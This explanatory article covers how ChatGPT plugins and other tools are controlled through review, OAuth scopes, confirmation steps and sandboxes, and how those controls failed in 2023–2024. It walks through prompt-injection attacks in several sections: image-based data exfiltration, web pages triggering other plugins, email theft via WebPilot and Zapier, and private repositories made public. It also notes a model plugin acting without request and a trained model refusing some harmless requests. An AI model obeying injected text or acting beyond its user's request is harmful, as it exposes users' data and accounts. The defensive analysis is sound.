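# Safety controls on ChatGPT plugins and other third-party tools: review, permissions and sandboxes

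## How a language model uses plugins, and where a platform can control them

A plugin is an add-on that lets a language model use other companies' software, such as a calendar, a mailbox, a shop or a company database. OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explained that a language model can only emit text by itself, so another process has to carry out any instructions the text contains. In 2023, "plugin" meant a web service with a short descriptive file called a manifest. Since July 2026, it has meant a package that can hold written instructions, account connections and tool servers, though the basic mechanism has changed much less.

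The platform, here OpenAI, is the company that runs the model and decides which outside software it may use. The host, here ChatGPT, is the program that passes messages between the model and everything else. A tool is one operation the model can request, such as searching mail or creating a calendar event. Since the model only produces text, most safety controls on plugins are rules about what other programs do with that text.

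### From a request to a booked meeting

A user might connect a mailbox and a calendar to ChatGPT, then ask it to read the latest email from a colleague, Dana, and book the meeting Dana proposes.

Before the model reads this request, the host has put descriptions of the available tools into the conversation. Each description contains the tool's name, a plain-language explanation of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, a formal list of the arguments it accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message, the block of instructions that opens a conversation, where they take up space like any other text. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 tools and letting the model search for the rest. Three tools matter for this request: one reads mail, one sends mail and one creates calendar events.

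The model picks the mail-reading tool based on its description and writes a structured call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for data. The call does not reach the mailbox unless the host recognises it and sends the request to the server that runs the tool. When the server returns Dana's email, the host appends it to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again on the whole conversation.

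On this second run, the model finds that Dana proposes Thursday at three. It writes a call to the calendar tool with a title, a time and Dana's address as guest. The host sends that call too, the calendar server returns a confirmation, and a third run of the model produces the sentence the user sees. OpenAI (2025) describes the same loop in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and says it repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

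The plugins of 2023 already worked this way. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, traced a request through them and noted that the platform mediated nearly all contact between user and plugin. One exception was when users signed in to the plugin's own service. The platform could therefore intervene in most exchanges, but it could not control what the plugin did on the developer's server.

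Some checks cover only the format of a call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the tool's schema. This mode can ensure that the guest field contains text, but not that the guest is Dana.

### One stream of text

When the model writes the calendar call, it uses text from several sources with different levels of authority. The Model Spec ranks these sources by the type of message that contains their text.

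| Text in the conversation | Who wrote it | Default authority |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's instructions | OpenAI | System |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' developers | That of the message that contains them |
| The request | The user | User |
| The tool call | The model | None |
| The email | Anyone who can send the user mail | None |

The second row warrants some caution, because a host that copies an outside developer's description into the system message can give that description higher priority than the user's own messages.

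All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI has published the format for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. In this format, special markers open and close each message, and a short header gives the role of its source. These labels identify the source of each message, but they do not prevent the model from acting on an instruction that comes from the wrong one.

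Database software does have a barrier of that kind. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token.

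Prompt injection exploits this gap. It is text in a web page, message, file or tool result that steers the model against its user's wishes. In the example, the email might contain instructions for the assistant to forward other messages from the mailbox. The user may never see these instructions, because they asked the assistant to read the email for them.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case, an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. The paper attributes the weakness to models giving a developer's instructions and a stranger's text much the same priority. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its sources and to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranked instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranked one. They also trained it to ignore every instruction embedded in browsing and tool results. The training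 improved defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63%, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

Ranking instructions does not settle the matter, because the user in the meeting example wants the assistant to take the time and the guest from the email, so the email has to influence what the assistant does. Under the Model Spec, tool results have no authority by default, but a higher-ranking instruction can delegate some to them. It is unclear how much authority the user delegated by asking for "the meeting it proposes". A line in the email that asks for a second guest could be part of Dana's proposal or part of an attack, and the wording may be identical in both cases.

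Models have become much harder to fool. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a hostile email, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of the company's GPT-6 models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and an average of 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that the model processed as an agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (July 2026) reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. In browser tests, the success rate was 3.7% without two additional safeguards and zero with them.

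These tests differ too much to compare the models, but they all show that attackers can still use the indirect route, as the email does. Even a success rate of a few per cent is useful to an attacker who can try many targets. At 3.77%, someone who wrote to a thousand mailboxes would succeed with about 38, if the test attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

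### Access without a password

Plugins generally reach private accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a service limited access to an account without sharing a password. The assistant in this example therefore has no password, and the attacker doesn't need one. The user's browser opens the mail provider's own sign-in page, where the provider lists the access ChatGPT would get and asks the user to approve it. If the user agrees, the provider issues a short-lived code, which the host exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that represents the grant. The parts of the account that the grant covers are called its scopes. Booking Dana's meeting takes two, one for reading mail and one for creating events.

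From then on, the host attaches the token to its requests, and the tool's server checks it. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guide tells developers to request only the scopes they need, enforce them on every call and reject expired or malformed tokens. According to Stytch, a company that sells sign-in software, such a rejection can make ChatGPT restart the authorization.

The model does not need to see the token, and keeping it hidden is safer. Anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can usually use it, and anything in the conversation may be repeated in an answer or in the arguments of a call. Wallace and colleagues point out that system messages may contain passwords, and they call attacks that extract such messages straightforward. OpenAI tells developers to keep secrets and tokens out of the data that a plugin's visual components receive. The model therefore writes the day and the guest,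 and the host then adds the credentials.

This prevents theft of the token but not misuse, because the model can cause the host to use the token even though it never appears in the model's input.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers call this situation a "confused deputy", after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

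Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program that someone else causes to misuse its valid authority.

The assistant is in much the same position. It uses the access that the user granted to the mailbox and calendar, but takes the details of its next action from text that the sender wrote. If those details put a stranger on the guest list and a passage from another email in the event's notes, the calendar server still receives a valid token with the right scope from a recognized host. Every identity check therefore succeeds, and nothing in the request shows that those details came from the email.

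Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler. David C doubts that models can be fixed as cleanly and calls them "inherently confusable". A programmer can attach the right authority to each request in a conventional program, but a model has already mixed the user's instructions with the sender's by the time it outputs a call.

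Platforms can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. David C relays a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Read strictly, this would rule out the automatic booking, since a stranger has no right to write to the user's calendar. The assistant could still draft the event for the user to enter. That loss of convenience explains why platforms mostly rely on a mixture of weaker controls.

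### Four controls on the same request

OpenAI's 2026 article on agent design borrows a distinction from older security engineering between a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. Here the email is the source and the invitation is the sink. Filters on incoming text can catch crude attacks, but OpenAI considers them inadequate against sophisticated ones, because recognising a manipulative message is about as hard as recognising a lie. The controls below therefore mostly limit what tools and code can do.

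**Who may publish a tool.** A reviewer can reject a fake calendar plugin that copies every event to its maker, or a plugin whose description misleads the model about its purpose. Review does not stop the hostile email, because the mail tool that delivers it is legitimate and works as intended. Approval may also mean less than a user assumes. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the company awards its Verified badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, and the badge does not replace an organisation's own security review.

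**Which account access the user grants.** Installing a plugin does not by itself give it access to an account, and OpenAI states that a plugin cannot reach content beyond the permissions of the connection it uses. If the user never granted permission to send mail, the mail provider will refuse a forwarding request even if the email has fooled the model. This is probably the most dependable of the four controls in the example, because it works even if nobody detects the attack. However, permissions are often broader than the task requires. Permission to read mail commonly covers the whole mailbox when the task needs one message, and permission to create events may cover events with any guest. Since invitations can include text, a plugin with that permission could leak information to guests even without permission to send mail.

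A host can let read actions, which only fetch information, run freely and require the user's approval for write actions, which change, send or delete something. The Model Spec lists sending an email and deleting a file as effects that may be difficult or impossible to reverse, and OpenAI's security guide tells developers to require human confirmation for irreversible operations. If the host applied this rule to the calendar, the user would see the event before it was created and could refuse an unknown guest.

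Approval works if the approval prompt shows the guest and the notes, and if the user reads them. A user who has approved twenty events that week may not notice an address that differs from Dana's by one letter. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises users to check what information an action would share. It also advises them to give specific instructions, because a broad one, such as to deal with the whole inbox, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. Requiring approval for write actions also doesn't protect against a false summary, because a summary changes no account and so triggers no prompt.

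**Which files and network addresses code can reach.** Suppose Dana attaches a spreadsheet of free dates and the model writes a short program to read it. The host can run that program in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses code can reach. OpenAI did this in 2023 with its code interpreter, which had temporary disk space and no internet access. Without internet access, the program cannot send the spreadsheet to an outside address, even if a hostile attachment has influenced the code. The panels that plugins display inside ChatGPT also run under network restrictions by default, but OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* warns that a misleading panel could still encourage a user to do something unsafe.

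The mail and calendar calls go from the host to outside servers without passing through the code sandbox. OpenAI tells plugin developers that code on their own servers is subject only to the network restrictions of the hosting environment they chose.

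## The first ChatGPT plugins in 2023: manifests, review and hosted sandboxes

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023. At first, users and developers had to join a waitlist, and the company gave priority to a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Twelve organisations had built the first plugins, including Expedia and Kayak for travel, Instacart for groceries and Slack for workplace messages. According to The Decoder, Zapier's plugin linked ChatGPT to many other services, including Gmail and Google Sheets, so a single plugin could reach many accounts. OpenAI ran two more plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter.

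### Testing before the launch

Before the launch, OpenAI's staff and outside collaborators red-teamed plugins, looking for ways they could cause harm. They found that plugins released without safeguards could perform sophisticated prompt injection, send spam and fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI used the findings to restrict risky behaviour and show users more clearly when a plugin was running, and cited them as a reason for releasing plugins gradually. The announcement gives no success rates from before or after these changes, so it is hard to judge how much they helped.

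Some of the experts who had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, still had doubts. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the roughly 50 testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, said plug-ins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop", and asked what would happen if a chatbot could get into someone's bank account. Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued that systems behave differently once people use them in the real world, and she wanted a public ledger of incidents. OpenAI replied that it had tested plug-ins before launch and would keep updating GPT-4.

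These were mostly predictions, but Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, had tested GPT-4 with plugins that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The system suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI blocked such results before it released the model to the public. Because the tools in White's test were harmless in themselves and the danger came from the user's request, a review of each plugin on its own would probably have passed them.

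### Who could publish a plugin

OpenAI's early page on plugin review, which the Chinese blog post *OpenAI最新官方ChatGPT聊天插件接口《插件安全审查流程》* reproduces with a translation, listed three states for plugins. At most 15 people, all with developer access, could install a plugin in development. Everyone with plugin access could install an approved plugin, and nobody could install a banned one. The 15-person cap limited the damage a faulty or hostile test plugin could do, and the developers testing it were also more likely than most users to understand the risk.

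The review was "largely manual", according to the same page. OpenAI took submissions in batches and promised an answer 14 days after each batch closed. Plugins had to be safe, useful and pleasant to use, but for the time being the company prioritized "new, magical experiences", such as searching a user's own documents or combining a flight search with a restaurant booking. A plugin could therefore miss a round even if nothing was wrong with it, so outsiders could infer little about its safety from a rejection.

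CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells tools for building chatbots, got about eight plugins through OpenAI's review and described the experience in *ChatGPT Plugin Review*. Some of its customers waited a day for developer access and others more than a month. The company believed a bot did part of the checking, because OpenAI twice rejected a plugin whose description didn't end with punctuation. Another plugin failed because its name had 20 characters, although the stated maximum was 20. OpenAI also rejected a plugin about Abraham Lincoln because its logo showed a different man. Developers had to supply two or three realistic questions for testing. A reviewer could see all of this without access to the developer's code.

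Iqbal and colleagues counted 799 plugins in the store on 1 August 2023 and wrote that a single reviewer was responsible for all of them. They cited a social media post by an OpenAI employee about having to test hundreds of plugins personally. The post suggests that each plugin got little time, though other people may have helped.

### A manifest and an API specification, line by line

Apart from the service itself, Kayak's plugin consisted of two short text files, the manifest and an API specification. The specification listed the requests that Kayak's server would accept, written in OpenAPI, an industry-standard format unrelated to OpenAI. The table follows the simplified version published by Iqbal and colleagues. Its third column lists the technical rules in OpenAI's developer documentation, and the fourth lists what depended on the developer's honesty unless a reviewer noticed a problem.

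| Line | Kayak's entry | Rule the platform could enforce | Developer's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manifest** | | | |
| `schema_version` | Version of the manifest format | Valid format | None |
| `name_for_model`, `name_for_human` | KAYAK in both | At most 50 characters each | The name fits the service |
| `description_for_model` | Searches flights, stays and rental cars | At most 8,000 characters | The text is accurate and does not manipulate the model |
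| `description_for_human` | The same text | At most 120 characters | It matches what the model reads |
| `auth` | No sign-in | ChatGPT uses the declared method | Any OAuth scopes are no broader than necessary |
| `api` | Format and location of the specification | Location on the plugin's own domain | The specification describes what the server does |
| `logo_url` | Kayak's logo | None beyond review | The logo fits the service |
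| `contact_email` | An address for problems | Same domain | Somebody answers |
| `legal_info_url` | A page of legal information | Same domain | The developer keeps to it |
| **API specification** | | | |
| `openapi`, `info` | Format version, title and description | Valid format | The description is accurate |
| `servers` | Kayak's website | ChatGPT calls only the plugin's own domain | The server handles data properly |
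| `paths`, `post` | One operation, a flight search | Encrypted connection | The user confirms any change to their data |
| `operationId`, `summary` | A label and a one-line explanation | Summary of at most 200 characters | The operation does what the summary states |
| `requestBody`, `schemas` | The data to send, including the departure point as text | Parameter descriptions of at most 200 characters | The plugin asks only for data it needs |

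The rules about domains were the strictest. ChatGPT looked for the manifest at a fixed location on the developer's domain and would not install a plugin without it. The plugin's server had to be on that domain or a subdomain, so that a plugin could not send ChatGPT's requests to a service its developer did not control. These rules established who received the user's data but did not limit what the recipient did with it. Iqbal and colleagues saw signs that OpenAI did not fully enforce its own restrictions.

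Confirmation was much weaker. OpenAI required developers to build a confirmation step for web requests that used the POST method, which submits data and often changes something, unlike GET, which normally fetches a page or a record. But the method was a poor guide to which requests changed something. Kayak's flight search, for example, used POST although it only looked up flights. A careless or dishonest developer could also leave out the confirmation, because ChatGPT did not add one.

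Approval also restricted changes to the manifest more than changes to the API specification. A developer who changed the manifest had to resubmit it, and OpenAI stated that it would remove plugins that changed. But ChatGPT fetched the latest API specification each time it made a request, so the summaries and parameter descriptions that the model read could change after approval. One participant in the developer forum thread *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note* understood the documentation to mean that OpenAI would remove a plugin only if its manifest changed.

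According to another forum thread, *Plugin review status is causing lots of confusion*, a plugin resubmitted with a legitimate update went back to "unverified" and got a red shield, which alarmed people who already used it. A participant suggested that OpenAI keep the approved version available until it had reviewed the new one. That would have spared users the warning and given reviewers a fixed version to check.

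### What the user saw and what the model saw

Users had to opt in several times before a plugin could run. According to Fast Company Middle East, they had to turn plugins on in the settings, under "Beta features", and then choose the plugin mode again for every new conversation. They also had to install plugins from the store and enable the ones they wanted. By taking these steps, users agreed to have a plugin available, but not to any particular action. MIT Sloan warned in its guide that some plugins sent users to another company's website to open an account, and that OpenAI did not directly verify those services.

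The store showed users the plugin's name, logo and short description. When a conversation began, OpenAI inserted a hidden message that gave the model a separate description of the plugin and a list of its available operations. This description could be up to 67 times as long as the one written for people, and no technical rule required the two to agree. The chat hid the details of plugin calls by default, but users could click an arrow beside the plugin's name to see the request and response.

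The model chose among plugins by these descriptions, as it does with any tool. If two enabled plugins offered flights, the wording could determine which one it called, or it might call both. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to write descriptions that attracted requests. CustomGPT.ai advised them to include plenty of relevant keywords, and asked ChatGPT to produce 100 keywords for a plugin about the American football player Tom Brady.

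OpenAI tried to limit this influence by banning deceptive or unnecessary instructions in manifests, API specifications and plugin responses, including instructions to avoid other plugins or to steer the model's behaviour. In the forum thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*, a developer pointed out that Expedia's approved plugin seemed to break this policy. Its responses contained instructions for the model to lay out the answer in a particular way, encourage further questions and never mention companies other than Expedia and its brands.

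Other developers in the thread defended such instructions. One had found that the model sometimes left out that a result didn't quite match the user's request, and that an instruction in the response often fixed this. The policy as written covered both instructions like this one, which steer the model to help the user, and bans on naming competitors, which steer it mainly to help the seller. OpenAI's approval of the Expedia plugin left developers unsure what the company would accept.

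Users could enable only three plugins at a time. An answer in the forum thread *Enable more than 3 plugins?* attributed the limit to context length, the amount of text that a model can process at once. Rickard (2023), in *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, had guessed at a similar reason, since ChatGPT probably copied each plugin's description into the prompt. Three descriptions of the maximum length would total 24,000 characters, not counting any specifications or responses. Another participant in the thread thought that more plugins would confuse the model, and had already seen it mix up Zapier with a similar plugin. The cap also limited the number of outside companies whose text could influence a conversation.

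### The browser and the code interpreter

OpenAI could restrict its own two plugins far more tightly, because it ran their code. The browser was text-based and could make only GET requests. It could open pages but not submit forms, which ruled out most purchases and account changes. OpenAI ran it as a service isolated from the rest of its infrastructure, so that a hostile page would be less likely to reach the company's other systems.

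The browser found pages through Microsoft's Bing and relied on Bing to filter out unreliable or harmful content. ChatGPT listed the sites it had visited and cited its sources so that users could check its answers. Two other controls protected publishers more than users. The browser identified itself to websites, and it obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages automated visitors should avoid.

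OpenAI wrote that restricting the browser to GET requests reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. A site's operator could still see which address the browser requested, and a page could still contain a prompt injection. Isolating the browser from OpenAI's other systems did not protect against such injections.

The code interpreter could run any Python program the model wrote, but only in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI put a firewall around the sandbox and capped the computing resources of each session. A session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so later programs could build on earlier ones.

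Users could upload a spreadsheet to the code interpreter, have the model analyse it and download the result. Because the code ran on OpenAI's servers, it could read the uploaded spreadsheet but not the other files on the user's computer. Later sandboxes that ran on users' own machines had to block access to such files in software. OpenAI acknowledged that a code interpreter without internet access was less useful, but called this the right trade-off to start with. The model was to reach outside services through third-party plugins instead, which the company described as a "safety-first method".

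### Code on the developer's server

For third-party plugins, that claim rested on limits to the requests ChatGPT could make. It could send Kayak's server only the kinds of request that Kayak had listed, and could not run arbitrary code there. A social network could, for example, let the model read posts but not write comments, which would reduce the risk of spam. These limits protected the service from the model quite well, but they gave the user much less protection from the service, because the plugin's code ran on a server that the developer controlled, outside any OpenAI sandbox.

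The safety of OpenAI's retrieval plugin depended heavily on the developers who ran it. OpenAI wrote and published the code, but developers ran their own copies. The plugin searched personal or company documents and added the best matches to the conversation. It had no external effects, so the main risk was that the wrong person would see a document. OpenAI told developers to add only content they had the right to use and share, and relied on them to comply.

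The platform could still limit what it sent to plugins. According to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI gave plugins a user identifier that expired within a day and did not carry over to another chat, which made it harder to profile a user. But ChatGPT could also send parts of the conversation and the user's country or state, and a plugin that required an account could link all of this to an email address. If a travel plugin then kept every search or sold the data to an advertiser, OpenAI had no technical way to stop it. The user had to rely on the legal page listed in the last line of the manifest.

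## How the first plugin controls failed, 2023–2024

### Web pages that set off other plugins

On 9 April 2023, seventeen days after OpenAI announced plugins, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a weakness in ChatGPT to the company. ChatGPT automatically loaded images whose addresses appeared in its answers, and a request for an image can carry text to the server that hosts it. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to send themselves parts of a user's conversation. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes an earlier version of the attack by Roman Samoilenko, which depended on users pasting doctored text into the chat. Plugins made that step unnecessary, because ChatGPT could fetch the doctored text from a web page.

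OpenAI did not at first limit where the chat window could send requests. It had cut its code interpreter off from the internet, but the window that displayed the answers could still load images from outside servers. In *Data Exfiltration via Images & Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, Rehberger wrote that OpenAI had called the image loading a feature and planned no changes. The company began to restrict it only in December 2023. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, described that first fix as imperfect but a step in the right direction.

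Rehberger had also noticed that a web page could make ChatGPT use a second plugin. While ChatGPT was reading a page for him, it started a flight search in Expedia's plugin because text on the page contained an instruction to do so. The search used only some time and computing, but he pointed out that a page could have triggered a grocery order in the same way if the user had a grocery plugin.

On 19 May 2023, Willison described a more serious attack in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. ChatGPT opened a web page through WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites. Text on the page led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier's plugin, then send out a summary of it in another WebPilot request. Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack on ChatGPT plugins that extracted private data.

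None of the existing controls stopped this. Both plugins were in the store and worked as intended, and the user had granted Zapier access to the mailbox. OpenAI's launch announcement had described plugins as acting "in response to a user's explicit request", but ChatGPT did not check whether a request came from the user or from a page it had just read. This made ChatGPT a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its valid access to carry out instructions from someone who lacks that access.

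Rehberger named the problem "cross plugin request forgery", after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. The browser attack is dangerous mainly when the command changes something, such as a router's settings. With ChatGPT, commands that only read data were dangerous too, because the model could pass on what it read. *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that instructions hidden in PDFs could also trigger other plugins. Microsoft was then preparing to support ChatGPT plugins in its Bing chatbot.

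Zapier quickly began to require a confirmation that only the signed-in user could give, according to Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. A confirmation link in the chat would have been weaker, because a hostile page could have made ChatGPT open the link itself. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for every plugin. He proposed that no plugin should be able to trigger another by default, and that users should see which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive.

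Zapier's solution was also inconvenient. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif wrote that having to approve each request on Zapier's website made the plugin worse to use. Saif, whose company had a plugin to protect, asked whether other developers had found a middle ground and what OpenAI was going to do.

### OpenAI's confirmation policy and Chat with Code

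OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023) introduced a way for developers to connect models to tools in their own applications. In it, OpenAI acknowledged a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data from a tool led a model to take unintended actions, and said it was working on this and other risks. In the meantime, it advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to have users confirm any step with consequences outside the application. Its examples were emails, online posts and purchases.

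This advice would have done little against the email demonstration. WebPilot could be a legitimate plugin and still fetch a malicious page. The attack's first step was reading an email, which changes nothing in the mailbox and doesn't resemble any of OpenAI's examples.

OpenAI also made user confirmation a condition for entering the plugin store. According to a participant in the forum thread *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, the review criteria required a plugin to enforce user confirmation before it took an action, with Zapier as the example, and to use OAuth if it acted in the world. Reviewers were therefore supposed to catch plugins that lacked the confirmation step.

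Rehberger's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, on Embrace the Red, counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth. He concentrated on those 51 because they probably acted on a user's behalf or had access to private data. He sampled a few over several weeks and found more plugins that a web page could misuse. He did not say how many he had tried, so his findings cannot give a failure rate for the 51.

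One plugin, Chat with Code, connected ChatGPT to a user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In Rehberger's demonstration, a web page led ChatGPT to make the user's private code repositories public. OpenAI had approved the plugin even though it had permission to make this change and did not ask the user first.

Rehberger wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little response. He also wrote to plugin developers, using the contact details in their manifests. Some never answered, and some of the web addresses led to missing pages. In August 2023, OpenAI began to show developers' contact details to users, according to Search Engine Journal's *Link Reader Disappears From ChatGPT Plugin Store*. OpenAI still depended on the developers to reply.

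An accident apparently led OpenAI to finally remove Chat with Code. A Reddit user who had enabled it and Link Reader, a plugin for reading web pages, reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks, without being asked. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* recounts that OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later because it did not require confirmation.

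In a note reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the developer wrote that OpenAI had found the plugin "too autonomous". The developer planned to require explicit confirmation before the plugin posted or deleted anything. This would have prevented the accidental issue, but the note included no such plan for reading private code. Rehberger warned that other plugins were still vulnerable and that read actions also needed protection.

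### A study of 268 plugins

Rehberger had looked for individual plugins he could exploit, whereas Iqbal and colleagues examined the whole store, using the 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023 and a few that appeared later. They worked until 31 July and published their study that September.

The researchers treated users, plugins and the platform as potentially untrustworthy, and considered attacks between plugins and users, between plugins and the platform, and between one plugin and another. To list possible attacks, they took known attacks on websites, phones and smart-home devices and kept those that the parties could carry out. They then looked for new attacks by working backwards from an attacker's goal through the ways to reach it.

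The researchers used the plugins to test and revise this list. A program downloaded the manifests from OpenAI's store and the API specifications from developers' servers. They read these files by hand and noted what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it needed access to an account. If a plugin looked risky, they installed it and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT. They also collected privacy policies, which they could compare with the data a plugin received.

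The table lists the main classes of risk. The last column counts plugins that could be used for an attack, whether or not anyone had done so. A plugin could belong to several classes, so the counts do not add up to the number of risky plugins.

| Parties | What an attacker could do | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| | Collect the user's data | 35 |
| | Take over an account on another service | 27 |
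| | Take over the user's computer | 2 |
| Plugin and platform | Take control of a ChatGPT session | 6 |
| | Divert or invent a plugin's responses | 1 |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Influence what another plugin receives | 2 |

The two plugins in the fourth row helped users manage remote servers. One of them, ChatSSHPlug, asked for passwords or private keys, so a dishonest developer, or anyone who broke into the developer's systems, could have taken over the servers. The researchers recommended that platforms support server management through OAuth or a similar method, so users would not have to give developers these credentials.

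Other plugins received more of the conversation than users might have expected. PDF Exporter turned ChatGPT conversations into documents, and in the researchers' test it received login details from earlier in the chat. According to its privacy policy, it did not collect, store or share personal information. The plugin needed the conversation to produce a document, and the researchers acknowledged that broad data collection could be part of the service, but they found no attempt to leave out personal details.

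To limit the data it received, a travel plugin called Magic stated in its description that ChatGPT did not need to ask for a name or email address. When researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health details, then asked it to arrange a trip, it sent all of this information to Magic. ChatGPT had arguably followed the instruction, since it had not asked for anything, but the instruction did not cover information the user had already given.

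AMZPRO, a plugin that wrote product descriptions for Amazon sellers, affected conversations even when nobody used it. The plugin's own description told ChatGPT to always reply in English. When the researchers enabled the plugin and wrote in another language, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session. This was fairly harmless, but a plugin's description could also have told ChatGPT to collect private data.

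The plugins also competed for requests. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin for any travel question. When the researchers enabled it with two other travel plugins, ChatGPT sent their travel requests to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. In another test, they enabled plugins from Tira, an Indian beauty retailer, and from Jio, then asked to shop with Tira. ChatGPT instead chose Jio's plugin, which also sold Tira's products.

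Some errors came from the model. When the researchers asked two shopping plugins for shoes, ChatGPT showed the same products for both, although one of the shops, Tira, apparently didn't sell shoes and the links to its site did not work. The researchers thought ChatGPT had probably invented the results, though they could not rule out a fault in the plugin. Even a perfect review of Tira's files would not have stopped ChatGPT from inventing an answer.

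### What the manifests revealed about review

Several problems were visible in files OpenAI already had. For example, the store listed two plugins called Upskillr with identical manifests and specifications but different developers. The service matched one developer's website, while the other developer's server did not respond when the researchers tried it. The researchers could not tell whether that second plugin was malicious, but a simple comparison of the files would have found the duplicate.

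OpenAI also approved plugins that seemed to break its rules. PlaylistAI asked users for money and mentioned the payment in its manifest, although OpenAI did not allow developers to charge for plugins. The manifest of edX, an online education company, used the words "ChatGPT" and "plugin", which OpenAI banned from descriptions. Another approved plugin had spelling mistakes in its description, although OpenAI had rejected one of CustomGPT.ai's plugins over a missing punctuation mark. Part of the problem was that reviewers applied the rules unevenly.

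Inspecting these files can show what data a plugin requests and whether its descriptions for people and for the model differ. For example, Tira's description for people said it sold beauty products, but its description for the model did not, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries. Reading the files takes little enough work to cover a whole store, so it is a useful first check.

The researchers could not see what happened on the developer's server. They could see that PDF Exporter received a conversation, but not whether it kept a copy. They also could not tell from a suspicious line whether the developer was dishonest, careless or just trying to get the plugin to work. They had to test whether ChatGPT would obey an instruction, and their results applied only to the model and files of that summer.

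A reviewer also learns little about combinations such as WebPilot and Zapier from the files of a single plugin. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms run plugins separately and control what passes between them, an approach that later researchers developed. Iqbal's group also recommended that OpenAI host the plugins' code, so that it could review each update and developers could not change an approved plugin's behaviour unnoticed.

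The researchers did not test OpenAI's review by submitting a malicious plugin, because real users might have installed it. Their evidence about review therefore comes from plugins that had passed, and they could not measure how many bad ones OpenAI had kept out. The store might have been considerably worse without review.

OpenAI concluded that the issues the researchers reported did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, replying that users and plugins were also at risk. OpenAI referred them to another forum for problems with the model, such as invented answers. The researchers also informed the plugin developers, and learned that at least one had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

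### Sign-in flaws at OpenAI and among developers

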